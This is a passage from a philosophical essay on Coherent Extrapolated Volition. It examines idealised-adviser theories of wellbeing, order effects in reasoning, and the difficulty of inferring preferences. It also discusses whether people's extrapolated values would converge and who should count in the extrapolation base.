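Sobel's later paper contains a partial answer. Something can suit you before you want it, which is why parents say "try it, you might like it" and travellers ask local people where to eat. If you would enjoy butter pecan ice cream once you tasted it, trying it doesn't threaten who you are. This is convincing for ice cream because your existing tastes determine whether you like it. But the blunt woman has to acquire a new emotional capacity before the advice appeals to her, so the person who likes the result has changed.

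Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her present motives and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that personal ideals are themselves among a person's motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already wants her adviser's greater kindness. CEV likewise extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. This answers Rosati's objection for a woman who wishes she were kinder, but not for one who is happy to be blunt.

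Her other argument is that the ideal adviser is not a coherent character. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy because eating one doesn't change which flavours you like. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder because each requires you to develop some sensibilities and stifle others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer either.

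Norlin thought that Rosati had raised vexing puzzles without proving that such an adviser is impossible. He also noticed that her arguments apply only if the adviser has to know everything about the options. If it needs to know only what the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might even accept the result. That is a large concession for a theory of what "good for you" means, but CEV would still be useful with it, because an AI that corrects only the mistakes a person could come to understand would still correct a great many.

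### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson made a similar point about CEV in general. A philosophical theory of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for people. They then tested Sobel's objections against a model they adapted from Bostrom, in which an AI simulates many versions of one person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade votes.

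Muehlhauser and Williamson claimed that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections. It gives the AI a way to combine the many voices, but the answer depends on who gets a seat. They worried that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". Somebody therefore has to define sanity before the vote and decide how many seats each age and path gets. The model is progress for an engineer, but it doesn't show that the person has one extrapolated volition for it to discover.

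The reply about amnesia is better. No member of the parliament has to live more than one life, so nobody has to forget anything or go mad from remembering. Muehlhauser and Williamson admitted that no member can then compare its own life with all the others from experience, and that some will misjudge how good theirs is. That seems tolerable in practice. gwern observed that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never err, a standard no moral system could meet.

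Yudkowsky questioned whether experience should have so much authority. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he didn't want the AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He wanted it to judge possible experiences by his current values, including his values about acquiring new desires. This answers Sobel's demand that the adviser live every life, but it also makes what counts as an improvement depend heavily on the person's present outlook.

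Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that the parliament does little about the adviser who thinks you would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suggested that the problem comes from a known quirk of human judgement. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and they measure both from their current position. If a life barely worth living scores 0, your actual life 60 and your idealised self's life 100, then your idealised self sees your life as a loss of 40, which feels like 90 if losses count 2.25 times. Judged as an outcome, your life is worth 60. The AI would have to remove such position-dependent judgements anyway, because they produce circular preferences, and the idealised self would then recognise small improvements to your life as gains.

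That works if the contrast is what misleads the adviser. It doesn't help if your idealised self has changed its standards and judges, on reflection, that your life has negative value. Another participant in the discussion argued that even then the obvious advice is to raise you to the idealised self's level, since anyone able to create that self could do the same for you. But you might not want the change, and if it replaced most of your memories and concerns, you might consider it a form of death.

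Calling the parliament accurate is also odd. Sobel's 2009 paper replies to the philosopher David Enoch, who compared idealising a person's desires to repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, no repair could make the watch more accurate. Enoch thought that if your desires make things good for you, there is likewise no reason to correct them.

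Sobel answered that the correction applies to your picture of the options. If you want something only because you falsely imagine what it is like, in a sense you don't really want it. In a careful ice cream test, you taste each flavour with a clean palate and the same level of hunger, and we can see that this is fairer without knowing your favourite beforehand. This is a good defence of "if we knew more" but a poor one of "were more the people we wished we were", because a test that changed the taster's preferences would no longer reveal the original ones.

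### When the order of arguments decides

The organisers of Sobel's ice cream test would also vary the order of the flavours, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. Order effects are harder to control for when someone is hearing arguments, because accepting one argument can change how she judges the next.

Suppose Maya has no settled view on whether people should be able to erase painful memories. One argument for allowing it is that suffering is pure waste if it teaches you nothing, so erasure is a kindness. An argument against it is that your memories make you who you are, so erasure destroys part of you. If she accepts the argument for erasure first, she comes to see attachment to an unbroken past as a superstition, and the argument against erasure barely persuades her. If she hears the argument against erasure first, she comes to see the wish for relief as a temptation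 to resist.

Maya's view on erasure can be scored from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour), starting at 0. The first argument she hears moves her 4 points, and an argument against a view she already holds moves her only 1 point. If she hears the argument about suffering first, she moves to 4 and then to 3, but if she hears the one about memory first, she moves to −4 and then to −3. If going over the same two arguments again never shifts her by more than a point in total, she stays on the side where the first argument put her. Both versions of Maya have heard every argument, and each can explain what is wrong with the other's position.

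One could reply that a wiser Maya would know about this order effect and correct for it. If she learned that the opposite order would have reversed her view, she might average the two results, get 0 and admit that she has no settled opinion. That would be sensible, and CEV would then leave the question open.

But the warning is itself an argument, and its effect depends on when she hears it. The Maya at 3 can reply that her counterpart fell for a superstition before anyone explained it to her, and the Maya at −3 can give an equally good explanation involving temptation. If each discounts the warning to a quarter of its force, it moves her by only 0.75, to 2.25 or −2.25. If Maya had heard the warning before either argument, she might have weighed the two equally. So the correction works best if it comes first, but putting it first is another decision about order.

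The AI could instead average over every possible order of the arguments, but then it has to decide what counts as one argument. If it splits the case about suffering into two arguments, one about nightmares and one about grief, there are now three arguments and six possible orders. Four of those orders start with an argument for erasure, so the average is likely to favor erasure, even though nobody has added a new reason.

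Many arguments would still persuade Maya in any order, such as a proof that the glass contains bleach. The reply about self-correction works if she cares more about avoiding views that depend on the accident of which argument she heard first than about keeping the view she has reached, but it fails if the first argument has changed what she would call an accident.

### Choosing between idealisations

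Order is one of many details that someone has to specify. Carlsmith examined the wider problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable relative to you if, and because, you would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. Those attitudes could be desires, judgements, plans or commitments. The process could involve full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, or a long debate and vote among representatives of different outlooks.

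These processes may lead to different values, and it is hard to say what would make one of them correct. You can't choose the process that produces the right values unless you already know which values are right, and you can't leave the choice to your idealised self without first picking a way to idealise yourself. David Velleman had noticed the same problem in Brandt's theory. Nobody can know everything, so giving someone complete knowledge means altering their mind, and different alterations could leave them with different desires.

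CEV is supposed to avoid this problem by letting people decide how to extrapolate them. That helps when the present person has a clear preference. But suppose Maya would be equally happy to develop through ten years alone in a library or ten years among people from many different cultures. After the library, she would value solitary study and recommend it. After ten years among other people, she would think solitary study had made her counterpart narrow. Each future Maya would endorse the process that produced her, and the present Maya has no preference that could settle which process to use.

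Carlsmith concluded that idealisation can't supply a single authoritative standard of value, at least without strong assumptions about how people's views develop. His conclusion still allows that people can be wrong about what they want, for example when they make mistakes about how to get something they already value. You can also imagine what any number of wiser versions of yourself would want and decide how much to defer to each. Carlsmith thought you have to take responsibility for that decision, because you partly create your values and can't wait forever for a hypothetical self to tell you what they are.

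This fits a living person better than it fits an AI. Maya can read for a year, travel for a year and decide as she goes. An AI that predicts her conclusions and acts on them has to choose a process of reflection for her, and if several are equally good, its choice is partly its own invention.

### Separating wishes from mistakes

Every process of idealisation begins with a model of the person as they are. To help the man with the bleach, the AI has to separate what he wants from his false beliefs and bad decision-making habits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that nobody can do this from behaviour alone.

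They split a person's decision-making into a reward function R, which describes how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which is the method, good or bad, that turns those values into action. Together, R and p produce a policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and can't recover both p and R from it, just as you can't recover two numbers from their product. Any R will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

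Suppose Omar plays a computer game until two in the morning every night. At least four accounts fit what he does:

| What Omar wants | How Omar chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To keep playing | Well | Leave the game on |
| To sleep | Badly, because he gives in to temptation | Help him stop earlier |
| To avoid playing at all | Perversely, by always taking the worst option | Take the game away |
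| Nothing in particular | By habit | Nothing |

Watching Omar for longer doesn't help. If he complains at breakfast that he should have gone to bed, we can keep the first account by adding that he enjoys sounding responsible. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. Describing Omar as a perfect planner who values exactly whatever he does takes hardly more space than describing his behaviour, and the same is true of describing him as a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite values. The realistic account, in which he wants sleep but has a weakness for games, probably takes longer to describe because it includes details that aren't needed to predict his behaviour.

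The builders must therefore make assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They could assume that people choose fairly well when a decision is simple and they have plenty of time, that regret usually indicates an error, or that the biases on a certain list are faults rather than preferences. They could also have the AI learn how people recognise one another's mistakes, since most of us would pick the second account of Omar without much thought. Armstrong and Mindermann called such assumptions normative, because no amount of observation can establish them.

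Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads minds as well as watching behaviour, which would give it much more evidence. It might find one process in Omar's brain that plans his week and another that responds to flashing lights. Someone would still have to assume that the planning process reflects what Omar really wants and that the other one interferes with it, though I think that assumption is reasonable for most people.

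### The wish not to be killed

Much of this matters less if the AI needs to detect only the most obvious wishes. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, one commenter imagined two people who live for a single day. Alice spends the day reading a good book, while angry baboons beat up Bob all day. The commenter easily judged Alice's life to be better. gwern objected that solving one easy case doesn't solve the general problem. That is true, but a safeguard may need to handle only the easy cases.

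Sobel's argument about incomparable lives and Rosati's about the chameleon adviser make it hard to rank a monk's life against a sailor's, but they don't undermine the wish not to be killed. Both the monk and the sailor would object to an AI killing them to make paperclips. The problem of too many voices is also harmless for this wish as long as the voices agree, whichever ones are included.

The order in which a person hears arguments could weaken her wish to live without reversing it. Some people might end up content to die if they heard enough pessimistic philosophy before anything else. If the AI found that a person's wish to live depended on the order, it would have no clear instruction either to protect her or to kill her.

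Carlsmith's problem becomes serious when the idealisation goes far beyond the present person. Nearly all modest idealisations will preserve the wish to live. But a very distant idealised version of Maya might believe that a copy of her in a computer is Maya, and see no harm in destroying her body once the copy is running, while the living Maya could regard that as her murder.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to the wish to live. A man who runs out of a burning house might want to burn and always choose the worst way of getting what he wants. A very weak assumption rules this out, namely that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of their aims. But the AI's builders have to supply that assumption, because the AI can't learn it by watching people run from fires.

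The real threat is the adviser who thinks you would be better off dead. Correcting for the exaggerated pain of losses removes only one reason the adviser might think so. Rosati's point about authority suggests that if you want to live, it shouldn't matter that some improved version of you disagrees. The builders could therefore forbid the AI to treat an extrapolated self's consent as permission to kill a living person who objects. But that would add a fixed rule of their own to the initial dynamic, and Yudkowsky wanted humanity's volition to choose such rules.

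## Would different people's extrapolated wishes agree?

Even if everyone has a definite extrapolated wish, an AI built on CEV has nothing to act on unless enough of those wishes agree. People often asked Yudkowsky how CEV would force these wishes to agree. He answered that it wouldn't, but he did have reasons to expect some agreement.

### Errors that drop out and hatreds that cancel

Some disputes rest on factual mistakes and should shrink as people learn more. Others arise from poor solutions to people's problems, and better thinking would help with those. Yudkowsky also expected less conflict from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were, and from decisions people wouldn't want their volitions to include, such as Fred's decision to kill Steve.

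In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would end up with the same moral views, but they agree that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences for society. If an AI could predict those consequences reliably, their dispute would end.

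However, correcting mistakes can also break up an agreement. Suppose Nadia and Tom both want to ban genetic changes to embryos because they mistakenly believe the changes make children ill. When they learn that the changes are safe, Tom drops his support for the ban because he has no other objection. Nadia still wants it because she realises that she also dislikes the idea of parents designing their children, which she hadn't needed to mention while the medical argument was enough.

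Yudkowsky also argues that when people's wishes are combined, mutual hatreds cancel out, because each side's wish to harm the other meets an opposing wish. His examples were Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. But he says the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other "like the photons in a laser".

Suppose, for example, that in a town of 100 people, 45 Reds want to harm the Blues, 45 Blues want to harm the Reds, and 10 people wish everybody well. A proposal to harm either group would lose by 55 votes to 45, because the 10 benevolent people would vote with the group being targeted.

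Hatreds cancel out only if they are mutual and fairly evenly balanced. If 80 people hate a group of 10, and the remaining 10 wish everybody well, a proposal to harm the hated group wins by 80 to 20, because shared hatred adds up just as love does. Yudkowsky could reply that much of the hatred would fade as people came closer to who they wish they were, but then the hated group's safety would depend on that fading, since cancelling does not protect them.

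Benevolent people can also want incompatible things. A missionary may want to save every soul through his religion, while an atheist who loves humanity just as much wants children to grow up without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two people who both think worship is extremely important but disagree about which god to worship. Their views look similar, yet each could probably strike a better bargain with someone who mostly cares about the environment than with the other.

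### What should the AI do if people want different things?

Yudkowsky doubted that everyone would converge on one morality. He expected extrapolation to find any moral argument so clear that every open-minded person must accept it, if one exists. But he thought it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory", and without one, people would have to settle the answer by making decisions. Arbital's entry also calls it unlikely that every human being embodies the same underlying moral questions.

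Where people still disagree, the AI is meant to leave the matter alone, even if that leaves it with nothing to do.

Arbital's entry argues that this still leaves plenty of ways to help. Suppose two people ask you for juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is a juice they both like, you should bring that. Otherwise, you could flip a coin to decide who gets their way, and bring a juice that person likes and the other doesn't mind. In either case, you shouldn't bring them poisoned juice. The entry calls it implausible that nobody can help a large group of people, since you could at least feed those who are starving.

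Some wishes are harder to reconcile than tastes in juice or pizza toppings. Most people don't care what their neighbours put on a pizza, and each person can have a different one. But suppose Nadia wants humanity to leave other galaxies untouched forever, and Tom wants to settle them. If the AI stops Tom's settlers, he loses, and if it does nothing, they leave and Nadia loses. On a question like this, doing nothing favours whoever can get their way without the AI's help.

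### Three people who agree only on what to avoid

Agreement can also fail when nobody is confused and each person's wishes are consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe represent three equally large groups of extrapolated people. Humanity could stay on Earth and live much as it does now, spread through the galaxy, change into a very different kind of being, or go extinct. The table shows how each person ranks these outcomes and rates them out of ten.

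| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stay (10) | Spread (9) | Change (2) | Extinction (0) |
| Ben | Spread (10) | Change (9) | Stay (8) | Extinction (0) |
| Chloe | Change (10) | Stay (9) | Spread (2) | Extinction (0) |

Ana and Chloe prefer staying to spreading, Ana and Ben prefer spreading to changing, and Ben and Chloe prefer changing to staying. Each of these votes is two to one, so whichever future the AI chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

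Voting in stages only hides the problem. If the group first chooses between staying and spreading, staying wins that vote but then loses to changing. If it starts with spreading and changing, the final winner is staying, and if it starts with changing and staying, the final winner is spreading. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strongly people feel, which might break the cycle. If the AI adds up the marks, staying gets 27 and the other two futures get 21 each. Staying wins mainly because Ben quite likes it, even though it is his third choice. But its lead depends on scoring each future relative to extinction. Suppose the AI instead puts the same preferences on a new scale, giving each person's least favourite of the three futures a 0 and their favourite a 10, and adjusting the middle one in proportion.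 Staying and spreading then tie at 18.75, and changing gets 15.

Extinction loses under every one of these methods, because it loses each vote three to nothing, whatever the order. An AI could therefore learn from these three people that it must prevent extinction. That supports the view of CEV as a safeguard, because an AI can prevent extinction without knowing what people will do with their lives. But the safeguard is limited, because the three people's wishes don't determine which other future the AI should bring about.

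This works only if a veto requires very broad agreement. If one person in three could block an outcome, Ben would block staying, Chloe would block spreading and Ana would block changing. Everyone would also block extinction, so no future would be permitted. Yudkowsky's idea that a "no" should need less agreement than a "yes" is sensible for a single narrow danger, but several easy vetoes can together rule out every option.

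A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a real disagreement of this type. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human, and that one run by AI successors might contain nothing we care about. Others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings. Both groups want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

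### Why today's agreement may not survive reflection

Besides wanting to avoid extinction, nearly everyone values health, wealth and being able to run their own life. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is only weak evidence that humanity already shares most of its values.

Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will agree that curing diseases is good. They may disagree once technology can provide exactly the life each one recommends. The life with the most pleasure might be continuous bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy, so the second person could consider it worse than an ordinary healthy life.

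People also have practical reasons to conform. In the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Outside pressure can thus change what people sincerely believe without a new moral argument.

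MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in straight lines one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. With future technology, people could also alter their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would let their views change in many more directions.

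This comparison shows how reflection could drive people apart, but not that it would. Walkers on a flat plain may drift apart, while marbles released around the inside of a bowl all roll to the bottom. The two sides disagree about whether moral reflection is more like the plain or the bowl.

Many societies have given up slavery and come to value democracy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this shows people's extrapolated wishes would converge. They argue that history shaped the values we judge it by, so we are bound to think it has moved in a good direction. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them won wars, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other benefit from being alike. None of these causes would necessarily continue after AI takes over most work. Some past progress also happened because mistreated people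 protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people who design digital minds could prevent it by making minds that never complain.

The paper asks whether most people would reach the correct view of what makes the future good, want to act on it, and get it precise enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. CEV needs less than this. It doesn't require people's shared wishes to be correct or precise, and the AI would act on them itself. So people could fail the paper's test completely and still agree on enough for an AI to prevent extinction and cure diseases.

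But the sceptics' argument does apply to anyone who hopes that CEV will choose the best future. Suppose two people become convinced that the AI should produce as much pleasure as possible. They still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, and on what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. If morality depends on people's attitudes, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why two people would settle all these details the same way. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

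If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But those truths might be so strange or demanding that people wouldn't want to follow them. Since CEV extrapolates what people would want, the result could be that everyone knows what is right but most people want something else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also question the common idea that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. They think shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to one narrow target. Either something about the world would draw very different minds to the same view, or humans would also disagree with one another. This argument is convincing for a precise theory of the best future, but not for the wish to stay alive, which nearly all humans have and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't share.

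### People who don't want to be extrapolated very far

Many people wouldn't want to follow a process of reflection wherever it led. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some to allow only reflection that keeps certain beliefs fixed, such as a religion or a commitment to the environment. They compare this to politicians, who usually choose advisers with a similar outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Other people might see their ideal selves as alien and have no interest in what those selves would advise.

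CEV promises to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, but the more control people have over their extrapolation, the more of their present disagreements they can keep. Suppose a devout man wants the AI to correct his factual mistakes but never to question his faith. If the AI respects this wish, he remains devout and still disagrees with an atheist. If the AI overrides it, the two may come to agree, but only because the AI ignored his own view of what counts as an improvement.

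Yudkowsky might say that the devout man would drop this restriction if he knew more. That may be true of some people, but if the AI starts by giving the man all the arguments against his faith to find out whether he would have wanted to hear them, it has already violated his restriction.

### Could people trade instead of agreeing?

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining than about convergence. People with different moral views can sometimes each get most of what they want. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob could start recycling if Annie stops littering. Groups could divide up the galaxies, as in Bostrom's proposal to keep only the Milky Way for people and animals. They could also pursue goods that they all value, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

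Trade works best when some people's wishes are easy to satisfy. Someone who wants a comfortable life needs only a tiny part of what a galaxy could provide. But someone who wants as many shrines to himself as possible will always want more matter to build them from. If several groups have unlimited ambitions and want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, they will gain much less from trading.

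Greater wealth won't necessarily make people more generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of that return.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

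An AI built on CEV could arrange a compromise if people's extrapolated selves would all accept it. But which compromise they would accept depends on how much power each starts with and what each would get if they reached no agreement. If people also disagree about what those starting conditions should be, the builders would probably have to choose them, because people's wishes would conflict there too.

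### What surveys of real people show

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested whether national cultures have been growing more alike, using answers collected from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Their values moved apart over that period. The gap grew most for values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar income per person held similar values throughout, while the values of neighbouring countries became more alike.

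Countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. If support for some freedom rises from 20% to 60% in one country and from 15% to 25% in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 35. Jackson and Medvedev's result counts against the idea that trade, travel and economic growth are already bringing everyone's values together, but it doesn't show that some countries are rejecting tolerance.

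It is harder to draw conclusions about CEV from this. The surveys recorded what people thought under very different governments and with unequal access to information. Nobody corrected their factual mistakes or gave them all the same arguments. If somebody did, people might disagree less, or they might disagree even more.

A closer test would give people who disagree the same evidence and plenty of time to discuss it, then compare any change in their views with that of a similar group that had no discussion. The participants would still have ordinary memories, loyalties and tempers, and would be arguing for only days or weeks. Movement toward agreement would be encouraging, but coherent extrapolated volition requires extrapolating much further than that.

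The finding about tolerance matters most for CEV's backup plan. If people can't agree on how to live, the obvious compromise is to let everyone live as they like, but that depends on tolerance. The surveyed countries have moved apart most sharply on this value, so an AI that left people alone by default would be taking one side in the disagreement.

### A quilt instead of a convergence

If disagreement is permanent, a society might do better to plan for it than to look for what everyone would eventually want. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they say the views are their own. The quilt image comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together many different pieces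 rather than seeing some deep truth more clearly.

"Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, polychrome quilt" (Leibo et al., 2025) rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would end up with one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. It names CEV as an example of this thinking and says that CEV treats disagreements as mistakes to filter out. The paper prefers to treat disagreement as a lasting result of different interests and ways of life.

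Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting agreement are about removing errors. But he didn't assume that everyone would converge on one morality. CEV can work despite a great deal of permanent disagreement, though it gives less guidance as the disagreement grows.

Leibo and colleagues also object that communities disagree about what counts as a good reason. Some rely on repeatable experiments, and others on sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or a consensus reached through discussion. This makes it hard to work out what people would want "if we knew more". A person who trusts a sacred text may think the AI's additional knowledge would lead them astray, and people with different standards of evidence may never accept the same corrections.

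Leibo and colleagues' further claim that even what we call facts depend on norms that vary between cultures seems too strong. A glass of bleach will poison a person whatever their community accepts as evidence. Leibo and colleagues themselves separate disagreements that come from incompatible values from those that better information might resolve, so CEV could still handle the second kind, which are its easiest cases.

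They point out that some real disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a fair warning against assuming convergence, but it doesn't settle the question. They also note that people are prone to motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion they already want. If that is why someone ignores good evidence, Yudkowsky would count it as a mistake for extrapolation to correct, but there may be no mistake if the person simply values something different.

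Leibo and colleagues challenge even the claim that people would agree on preventing extinction. They note that many cultures put sacred values above survival, and they argue that "prevent human extinction" becomes controversial once someone asks what people would have to give up for it and which parts of human life it must preserve. People who would die for their faith or their country usually want it to continue after they are gone, so they have a strong reason to oppose human extinction. But they might still object to some ways of preventing it. If an AI kept people alive by destroying their religion, they would consider that a disaster too.

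They want institutions that help people live together despite their differences, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, rather than a shared set of values. Communities would shape the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and many overlapping authorities would share control. Such institutions can work without everyone's agreement. A person may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was fair, or obey a law they hate because the state enforces it.

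CEV might lead to something similar if extrapolated people wanted it. However, Leibo and colleagues consider it dangerous for any single person, AI or group to gain overwhelming power, and CEV would start by giving that power to one AI. Their alternative depends on people and institutions remaining strong enough to check the most powerful systems. They want ways of giving feedback to AI that get stronger when somebody tries to manipulate them. This is a reasonable aim, but it would be very difficult to achieve against a superintelligence.

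### How little agreement would be enough?

How much the AI could do would depend on what people's extrapolated wishes had in common. Those wishes might agree only on survival, on the best future, or on something in between.

| What people agree on | What the AI could do | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity should survive | Prevent extinction | Whether the survivors live well |
| They should also have food and medical care | Provide emergency aid | What people should do afterwards |
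| They should settle other questions by a particular method | Set up that method | What the method will decide |
| One future is better than the others | Help bring it about | Mostly details |

If people's extrapolated wishes agreed only on survival, CEV could still protect people from an AI that would turn them into paperclips, but not necessarily from existential risks that leave them alive. Agreement on food and medicine would make life much better, but it wouldn't settle what people should do with other galaxies or whether they should become different beings.

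CEV gives no guidance on what to do with the future if people disagree even about how to decide. They can disagree about the future itself and still get an answer if they all accept a constitution, a lottery or a way of dividing things up. Agreeing on a method may not be easy, though, because people can often see which one favours them.

Ana, Ben and Chloe could draw lots between staying, spreading and changing. If their marks also reflect how they feel about taking chances, each person can value the lottery at the average of the marks they gave the three options. That average is 7 for Ana, 9 for Ben and 7 for Chloe, so all of them much prefer the lottery to extinction. But Ana and Chloe would rather stay on Earth for certain, which they rate at 10 and 9, so the three would disagree about whether to use the lottery. Staying beats the lottery by two votes to one, even though it loses to changing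 by the same margin.

People today might accept a fair procedure because they don't know who will benefit from it. But if extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, they probably also know which constitution would favour them and how most of the votes would go. The knowledge that is supposed to bring their wishes together could therefore make it harder for them to agree on a procedure.

The AI would face a difficult choice if people agreed on survival but not on how to decide anything else. It could prevent one particular disaster and then shut down, leaving people exposed to the next one. Or it could stay in control to keep them safe, and decide for itself how closely to watch them and what they may build. Their agreement that they want to survive wouldn't settle how much freedom they would give up for it.

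## Whose wishes count, and what protects a minority?

Whether people's extrapolated wishes agree also depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates, a group called the extrapolation base. By default, the base is every human now alive, each with the same weight. It includes babies and people in tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals, the dead or people not yet born.

### Why stop at living humans?

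Arbital's entry gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. First, the programmers could be wrong about how much animals matter. If animals do deserve a say, people's extrapolated wishes can give them one later, but votes given to animals at the start might be permanent. Second, nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. Animals might outvote humans and choose a world where they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals. Third, people who don't care about animals might think it unfair to give animals votes. Someone who does care can use her own share of influence to protect them.

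A programmer could also use the first two reasons to exclude strangers, as the entry acknowledges. Strangers might want something horrible too, and the programmer's own extrapolated wishes could always include them later. The third reason is political. People, unlike animals, might pay for the project, decide whether to allow it, and get angry with a team that ignores them. On this view, "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

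Excluding the dead is harder to justify. Some of them, such as I. J. Good, contributed a great deal, and their wishes were recognisably human. According to the entry, the living can include them later if they want to, and Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, can't object to being left out. Future people can't object yet either, so the same reasoning would exclude them.

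But babies and uncontacted tribes can't complain about an AI project, so the entry gives other reasons to include them: ignoring powerless people is more jerkish when they are alive than when they are dead, their relatives might take offence, and they will live in the future the AI shapes. The last reason also applies to future people, and it is hard to see why it would cover a baby born the day before the AI starts but not one born the day after.

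The commenter who complained that equal weight takes influence away from researchers and investors also doubted that equal weight is a Schelling point, and listed some alternatives. A rich person might want votes to follow current influence, a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. None of these stands out so clearly that people couldn't argue for another.

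The commenter then imagined becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave everyone with what they already have, and people would have reasonable objections to either. Enormous growth would make it easier to satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, since there would be plenty for everyone. It would help less with people who care about what happens in the rest of the world, because their wishes compete for the same resources.

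I think the commenter is right that equal votes for the living need an argument. A decent one is that nobody has to prove their worth to get a vote. But this is a moral argument, and the programmers would have to accept it before the AI had extrapolated anyone's wishes.

### Choices the designers can't hand to the AI

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), made this point about every proposal to build an AI on society's values. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), he wrote that designers must decide who counts (standing), how the AI finds out what those people value (measurement), and how it combines the results (aggregation).

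Designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because these decisions determine how the AI would figure it out. The AI could change the rules later, but only by a process that began with the original group. Baum compared this to women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum's examples show how much the outcome depends on who has standing. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, so counting children could change many results. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, but people tend to value future benefits less than present ones. AIs can copy themselves, so if every copy had a vote, they could outvote all the humans. He thought denying them the vote for this reason would arguably be unjust, and compared it to apartheid, under which South Africa's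 white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

Measurement is not neutral either. Baum cited a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. Their estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. A benefit ten years away is worth nearly twice as much as the same benefit today at a rate of −6%, and nothing at an infinite rate.

CEV is supposed to deal with such inconsistencies by asking what people would think on reflection, but Baum doubted that reflection always improves people's views. He pointed to the philosopher David Benatar, who argued carefully that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumed that Benatar hadn't wanted this before he thought about it.

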